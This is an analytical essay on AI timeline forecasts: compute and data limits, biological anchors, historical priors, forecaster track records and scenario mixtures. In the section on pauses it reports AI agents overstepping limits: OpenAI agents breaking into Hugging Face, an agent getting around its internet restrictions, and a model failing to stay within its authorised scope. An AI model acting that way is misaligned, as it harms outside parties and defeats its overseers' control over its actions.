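Money may be the first limit. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, and their cost 2.35-fold. At that rate, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable. Once spending stops growing, computing power can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. The computing power used in the largest training runs would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but would take until about 2050 to grow another 2,000-fold.

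One reader expected 1.56-fold growth instead, because factories would keep expanding and chip makers would have to accept lower profits. Nesov replied that even eliminating those profits would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

Other sources of growth are also running out. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but Epoch AI's *Longest training run* argues that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomical, a limit that developers would reach around 2027. Power is another problem, because the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need nine gigawatts if the trend continued, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Companies could get around this by spreading a training run over several sites.

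Text may also run short. Nesov estimates that the largest model of 2028 would ideally train on 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest datasets developers had disclosed contained about 40 trillion. Repeating the same text five times works almost as well as using new text, but further repetition helps less and less. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words and that images, video and audio could triple the supply of data.

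So far, growth in AI computing power has slowed only a little. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that computing capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic will grow about fourfold in 2026. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will become more cautious as projects get larger and take longer to pay off. A marked slowdown around 2030 is therefore quite plausible.

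### Would more compute still help?

Toby Ord expects progress to slow even if companies can buy the computers. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, has given developers another source of progress, but Ord thinks the easy gains will soon run out. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He added that this training improves only skills that developers can check and care about, so benchmark scores now exaggerate progress in other skills.

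*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reply to Ord, points out that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.4 times. Effective compute would therefore grow tenfold every 1.6 years even if spending stayed flat. At that rate, the millionfold increase needed to halve the error would take just under ten years, so developers could halve it by the mid-2030s and again by the mid-2040s. Nobody knows how many halvings it would take to build an AI scientist. Ord's argument supports slower progress, but it leads to the 2060s only if algorithmic progress slows or AI still has very far to go.

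### How much delay would a slowdown add?

Slower growth in compute may also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. Because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons.

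They then used OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under that forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. They also found weak evidence that each increase in compute yields less improvement than the one before. If that is also true, even a one-week horizon arrives seven years later than the trend suggests, instead of two.

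The same rule gives a date for reaching the 20,000-hour horizon, which the earlier calculations used to represent a major research programme. Suppose compute growth drops from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year at the end of 2028. If the horizon was doubling every four months before the slowdown, it would then double about every 15 months and reach 20,000 hours in September 2031 instead of September 2029. If it was doubling every seven months, the date would move from May 2032 to late 2041. To delay the date to 2065, compute growth after 2028 would have to fall to about 3% a year in the first case and 13% in the second. Even if spending stopped growing, compute growth would not fall that far unless hardware also nearly stopped improving.

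A late date is easier to get from Cotra's anchors, because some of them require far more compute. The table starts from the 3e23 FLOP of the largest training run in 2020 and assumes that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until the end of 2028. After that, the columns differ:

| Anchor | Growth continues | Training compute slows to 1.4-fold a year | Algorithmic progress slows in proportion | Algorithmic gains run out |
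|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium horizon (3e34 FLOP) | 2031 | 2033 | 2039 | 2039 |
| Long horizon (1e38 FLOP) | 2035 | 2039 | 2052 | 2063 |
| Evolution (1e41 FLOP) | 2038 | 2043 | 2063 | 2084 |

Training compute grows 1.4-fold a year in each of the last three columns. In the last one, algorithms improve threefold a year until they are 100,000 times as efficient as in 2020, the most generous limit Cotra considered, and then stop improving. Arrival after 2060 therefore requires that training need a very large amount of compute and that computing and algorithms both progress more slowly. The long-horizon date in the last column also assumes that computing gets about 130,000 times cheaper over 35 years, so it could come later still if hardware approaches physical limits.

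These calculations leave out AI's own contribution to research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a software-only feedback loop. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of computing power may well not prevent one. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, because companies would invest more in algorithms.

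### Is something essential missing?

More compute would not help if current methods can't produce a scientist at any scale. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). People and animals learn how the physical world behaves by watching it and acting in it, while a language model learns mostly from text. Developers can't simply train on video in the same way, because there are vastly more possible next frames than next words. LeCun proposes predicting an abstract description of what will happen instead of every pixel. A reader of Nesov's essay who summarised this argument in 2025 noted that it was not yet clear how to do this efficiently.

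In a 2025 survey of researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But the survey question did not cover how soon better approaches would come, and the Cybernews poll showed that people can doubt scaling and still expect AGI early.

The results of 2026 have weakened some of the specific objections. Karnofsky quoted three that Cotra had heard from experts with late forecasts: AI needed much more data than people do, could not transfer what it had learned to a slightly different context, and seemed incapable of much structured logical or causal reasoning. The claim about logical reasoning is very hard to maintain after the Riemann proof. The claim about transfer is weaker too, since ordinary commercial models have done useful theoretical work in several fields. But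 the proofs don't show that AI can learn from as few examples as a person can, an ability that matters most in sciences where each example is a costly experiment.

Nesov also suggested that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. In a study he cited, models trained this way beat the original models when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but the originals overtook them after between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. The Navier–Stokes proof makes a low ceiling on what this training can achieve less likely, because few people would have expected any earlier model to find the proof in a few hundred tries. But OpenAI used thousands of agents and an automatic checker, so we can't tell from the proof how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning.

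The lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience, is a stronger objection. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. An agent can take notes, but it doesn't become a better chemist over three years in a laboratory, as a doctoral student does. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem needed 88 hours, so their success is little evidence of whether agents can improve over years. Better notes and frequent retraining might be an adequate substitute for continual learning. Research judgement also remains in doubt after METR's November tests.

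A missing ability leads to a late date only if researchers take a long time to find it. If their chance of finding it is the same every year, a chance of about 2% gives even odds that it will still be missing at the end of 2060, while a 4% chance gives a median of 2043. Finding several missing abilities would take longer. If there are three, each with an independent 4% chance of being found each year, the chance that researchers will have all three by the end of 2060 is only 42%.

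Rates this low are possible, but recent history makes them look pessimistic. Deep neural networks began to dominate image recognition in 2012, the transformer design behind today's language models followed in 2017, and the first models trained to reason at length came out in 2024. Nobody knows whether the missing ideas are about as hard to find. But far more people are now looking for them, with far more computers, and AI has begun to help.

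### Pauses of months and delays of decades

AI companies showed in 2026 that they will sometimes stop work for safety reasons. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company had paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

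These interruptions were short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic's pause fell within the same year that METR found the company's progress was accelerating.

A pause can also delay AI progress by less time than it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the path from an automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the pace of progress. Without restraint, the path takes about 18 months. By the paper's equations, if all research stops for two years at the start but companies keep installing chips, the path takes only six and a half months once research resumes. The two-year pause therefore delays the result by about one year.

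Catching up in this way can recover at most the original 18 months. A ten-year pause would still delay arrival by about eight and a half years, and one that also stopped the growth of compute would delay it by the full ten. To move the date from around 2030 to the 2060s, governments would therefore have to enforce restraint for roughly a generation in every country able to build such AI.

There was little political sign of this in 2026. Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, but it is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A serious disaster could change the politics quickly. A war that destroyed the leading chip factories could also cause a long, unintended delay.

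### Seventy years without success

People have been trying to build general AI since the field began in 1956 and have not succeeded. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what follows from this fact alone. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received a yearly message on how much effort was going into AI and whether anyone had built AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost.

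The simplest answer uses Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failures, so the chance for 2027 is 1 in 72. The probability of failing every year through 2060 is

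71/72 × 72/73 × … × 104/105 = 71/105

That leaves 34/105, or about 32%, for success by the end of 2060. The probability reaches 50% after another 71 years, in 2097.

Davidson thought Laplace's rule was badly flawed in this case. It implies that the founders of the field had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. The same reasoning would predict that a building finished a month ago will probably stand for only about another month. He replaced the 50% with a lower estimate, based on how often other ambitious projects succeed, and preferred about 1 in 300. He also considered starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Extending his method to the end of 2026 gives these results:

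| First-year chance of success | Start of the count | Chance by the end of 2060 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 32% | 2097 |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 2000 | 56% | 2053 |
| 1 in 100 | 1956 | 17% | 2195 |
| 1 in 300 | 1956 | 8% | 2395 |

The median varies by more than three centuries across the rows, although they all use the same fact, that nobody has succeeded yet. The very late dates come mainly from assuming at the outset that AGI is extremely difficult. Seventy years of failure is not unusual. Davidson listed eleven major scientific and technological goals that people eventually achieved, and their median time to completion was 75 years. The list leaves out goals that nobody reached, so it makes success look easier than it is.

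The result also depends on how one measures effort. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted each year as a trial, 8% when he counted growth in the total work done by researchers, and 15% when he counted growth in training compute. Combining these approaches and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he estimated 8% by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%).

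If each doubling of training compute counts as a trial in Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by a given date depends on how fast compute grows. Davidson's figures imply that the compute used in the largest training run doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020, and fourfold growth a year since then adds 12 doublings. The rule then gives a 49% chance of AGI by the end of 2060 if fourfold growth continues, but only 19% if growth slows to 1.4-fold a year from 2027.

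One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection by testing a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After about fifty years, its yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

A more serious weakness is that the method excludes, by design, evidence of how close AI is to the goal and how quickly it is approaching. The person in isolation would not know that time horizons had grown from four minutes to about 12 hours in three years. Davidson acknowledged that some people consider such evidence the most important, and his later model, which used measured growth in compute, gave a median of 2043. The historical argument is a reasonable starting point for someone who thinks current measurements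 are almost no evidence about general AI, but everyone else should revise it heavily.

### Which combinations lead past 2060?

Judging by compute alone, arrival in the 2060s or later requires several conditions to hold together. Spending must level off by about 2030, algorithmic progress must slow sharply or stop, and the compute required must be near the long-horizon anchor or higher. Cotra gave a combined 35% of the weight to anchors that high and to the possibility that none is high enough. AI must also fail to speed up its own development enough to make up for the slowdown. These conditions are related, because a collapse in investment would leave researchers with fewer computers for experiments and less money to look for new methods.

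A missing ability could delay AI past 2060, even if compute kept growing, if researchers had only about a 2% chance each year of discovering how to build it. Smaller delays, none of them extreme by itself, could also add up. For example, if researchers discovered how to build the missing ability in 2043, AI then needed 15 years of laboratory experience to become a competent scientist, and governments imposed a five-year halt that also froze compute, the date would be 2063. Slow progress in robotics could delay HLMI further, because HLMI includes manual work.

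Enforced worldwide restraint would be enough without any technical obstacle, but it would have to last for decades.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make people reconsider late forecasts: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both would be strong evidence against a forecast that relies on slow progress in computing and algorithms, but weaker evidence against one that relies on the difficulty of learning from physical experiments.

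## How accurate have such forecasts been, and how wide should the uncertainty be?

Nobody has a track record at predicting when general AI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived yet, but two kinds of past forecast offer an indirect check. People have been naming years for human-level AI since the 1950s, and the years that have already passed were too early. Forecasters have also predicted when AI would reach smaller milestones that it has since reached, and most of the recent forecasts were too late.

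### Sixty years of predicted dates

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the year to which the predictor gave even odds, or the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Each survey counted as one prediction, that of its median expert. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong notes that the collection includes his own 2007 guess that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stands by.

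The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Their predictions also looked much like non-experts'. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as were 13 of the 33 (39%) from journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 of these 95 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern.

One popular explanation is that people choose about twenty years because it is near enough to make the work seem important but too far away for them to be embarrassed soon. Another is that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested the second explanation on 55 predictions and found that only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

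There were good reasons to expect poor forecasts of AI. People develop reliable judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and an AI researcher who names a year two decades away gets no such quick feedback. New ideas are also much harder to predict than steady work. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when a famous problem will be solved, and in AI nobody knows which ideas are missing.

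In a later study of five famous AI predictions, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

The failed predictions are weaker evidence for late dates than they seem. A prediction for 2050 could not have failed by 2012, so every failed prediction in the collection had to be for an early date. More have failed since, including one from 2011 that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade. Nobody can score the late predictions until general AI arrives.

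Recent surveys still fall within the traditional range. The median dates in the last two AI Impacts surveys and the LEAP panel's conditional date for AGI were all 18 to 24 years away. Sarma and colleagues call this pattern a "moving horizon" and caution that the evidence for it comes from a small dataset. A habit of answering "about twenty years" may have influenced the latest answers, but it can't explain why the date in the AI Impacts surveys moved from 2061 to 2042. That habit would make the date later with each survey.

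### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and the technologies involved. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what happened in AI.

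| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Faster progress in language models contributed to all four outcomes, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen.

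The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists, but the actual cost was $7.50. The two groups expected machines to remove 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The participants did not underestimate new technology in general, so their errors about AI need a more specific explanation.

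Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. General AI fits neither description, and predicting no change would mean predicting that it never arrives.

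A later example is more favourable to trend extrapolation. ForecastBench compares AI models' forecasts with those of superforecasters using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the gap would close in about 15 months, in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

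Superforecasters, experts and the public all expected AI to beat superforecasters later than the straight-line extrapolation did. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The institute's 2026 update is titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity falls short of beating them, and the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, but the extrapolation will probably prove closer than any of the three medians.

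### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

The LEAP panel made its forecasts after the tournament's early surprises, and many of them were still too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
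| METR's 80% time horizon | Medians of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

The programming result looks the most dramatic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025, five years ahead of the median expert's forecast. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of that year. But a reader commented that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The reader added that earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the total by only two.

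The time-horizon forecasts were too cautious, but not extremely so. Todd had predicted a time horizon of six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought this was on track.

### Who was too optimistic?

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a group with very different expectations. Its 421 forecasters came mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where they expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. Todd's forecast for a year later was below that result, although it was among the higher ones on the LEAP panel. So the choice of forecasters can affect accuracy as much as the difficulty of the question does.

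The same group overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, forecasting a score of 88% when the actual score was 80.9%. It also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. But it underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the companies reached $30.4 billion.

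In October 2026, Todd scored AI forecasts by researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and himself. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. For three of his own five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated range, and the other two forecasts were much too low. He may also have been too optimistic about revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $100 billion in July. Superforecasters had expected the two companies to reach only $90 billion by the end of the year. Like most forecasters, Todd correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

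He gives two main reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread percentages. Under steady exponential improvement, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so progress can be rapid even when scores are low.

Surprisingly, Todd concludes that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen within six months, he suggests, one should have expected it to take six to 18 months. This rule is useful but rough, because leaders make many informal claims and there is no fixed list of which ones to count. Allowing up to three times the stated wait also makes the range very wide for longer forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that in January 2026 Amodei predicted AI at the level of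 Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Tripling the longer wait gives January 2032, but Todd tested his rule only on much nearer events.

### Do low benchmark forecasts mean general AI will come sooner?

These results weaken the case for late dates that depended on slow progress. The median LEAP expert expected time horizons to grow much more slowly after 2026, and seems to have relied on this slowdown in dating AGI to about 2050. If horizons keep growing at the recent pace, that date loses part of its support. The revenue forecasts add to the evidence against late dates, because revenue is harder for developers to inflate than benchmark scores, which they can raise by training a model for the test.

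Suppose an expert in 2026 expects AGI in 2050, 24 years away, and then learns that benchmark scores are improving twice as fast as she had thought. If everything still missing improves at the same rate as the benchmarks, the wait halves and her date becomes 2038. If benchmarks track only a third of what is missing, eight of the 24 years become four, and her date moves only to 2046. The other 16 years might be needed for progress in laboratory skill, robots or learning from experience. Forecasts that have already come due provide almost no evidence about which case is right.

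Two people can also make the same benchmark forecasts but disagree about AGI. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades and considers benchmarks a poor guide to it. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as the rest, so recent accuracy did not show which group had the better long-range dates.

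The 2022 tournament had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks. Forecasting those risks is different from forecasting a date for AGI, but both raise the problem of judging distant forecasts by near ones. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had much changed the other side's views.

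Benchmark scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to general ability. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed 57% of the answer options that researchers had removed from MMLU questions, which suggests it may have seen the test during training. They also note that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that contributing mathematicians learned of this only later. Both are reasons to treat a surprising score as a smaller surprise about general AI, but they don't show that progress was illusory, because AI has since proved new theorems.

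The tournament's forecasters also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and specialists at 9%. This will be a better test of their accuracy because it concerns general AI rather than an exam, although it depends on one person's opinion.

### Several methods, but not several independent witnesses

No method yet has a track record of predicting the arrival of general AI. Sarma and colleagues stress that forecasters have no resolved AGI forecasts from which to learn how far to trust new ones, and that skill at short, well-defined questions may not carry over. They rate the evidence for growth in computing, rising investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust, but give specific dates a low rating. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how well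 it predicts a particular year.

Surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all moved earlier, and Sarma and colleagues also treat this as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. But they are only partly independent. The AI Futures model uses METR's time horizons, updates to Davidson's model use Epoch's data, and people who answer surveys read about both. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to the same errors. Forecasts of early arrival may also attract money that makes it more likely.

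A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of an average. If n methods are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent methods. With five methods and a correlation of 0.6, that is 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5. The correlation is invented, because nobody can measure it before AGI arrives. But a forecaster who sees five methods agree on the 2030s should not be nearly as confident as five separate confirmations would justify.

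### Combining scenarios

Averaging the dates from different models hides the possibility that one of the later dates is right. A better approach, called a mixture, is to give each scenario a weight, estimate the probability of late arrival within it, and add up the weighted probabilities.

Three scenarios are enough to show the method. In the first, recent trends continue. In the second, limits on money, chips or data slow progress. In the third, current methods fail and researchers need a new paradigm, a possibility that Sarma and colleagues associate with dates in the 2050s or later. All the numbers below are illustrative.

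| Scenario | Weight | Chance of arrival after 2060, or never | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Slowdown | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| New paradigm needed | 10% | 70% | 7.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 15.7% |

This forecaster thinks the trend will probably continue, yet gives about a 16% chance that AI arrives after 2060 or never. Nearly half of that comes from a scenario she considers only 10% likely. If she also puts the chance of AI arriving by the end of 2035 at 75%, 15% and 3% in the three scenarios, her overall chance is almost exactly 50%, so her median date is about 2035. The median alone doesn't show the 16% chance that AI takes at least 25 years longer or never arrives.

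Changing only the weights gives very different answers:

| Trend continues | Slowdown | New paradigm needed | Chance of arrival after 2060, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 16% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 29% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 50% |

The forecaster in the last row has a median of 2060. This forecaster agrees with the first about what would happen in each scenario and disagrees only about which scenario is likely. Karnofsky's forecast also gave about even odds by 2060, and the unconditional reading of LEAP gives a little over even odds by then, although neither was built from these scenarios.

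The probabilities within each scenario also affect the total. If the first forecaster raises her chance of late arrival under a slowdown from 25% to 50%, the total goes from 16% to 23%. If she decides there is a 10% chance of arrival after 2060 even if the trend continues, because benchmarks may fail to measure something important, the total becomes about 20%.

We can't derive the right probability for each scenario from past forecasts, but their errors are a reason to avoid very small probabilities. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance before it happened, and the confident predictors of earlier decades apparently underestimated the chance of long delays. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 should therefore assign substantial probability to a paradigm still being missing, and someone who expects it in the 2070s should assign substantial probability to the trend continuing.

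The weights should also change as time passes. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2035, the first forecaster should lower her weight on the continuing trend from 60% to about 30%, because that scenario made arrival by then likely. Her weight on the slowdown would rise to about 51%, and her weight on the new paradigm to about 19%. Without any other news, the probability she gives to arrival after 2060, or never, would nearly double, from 16% to 31%.
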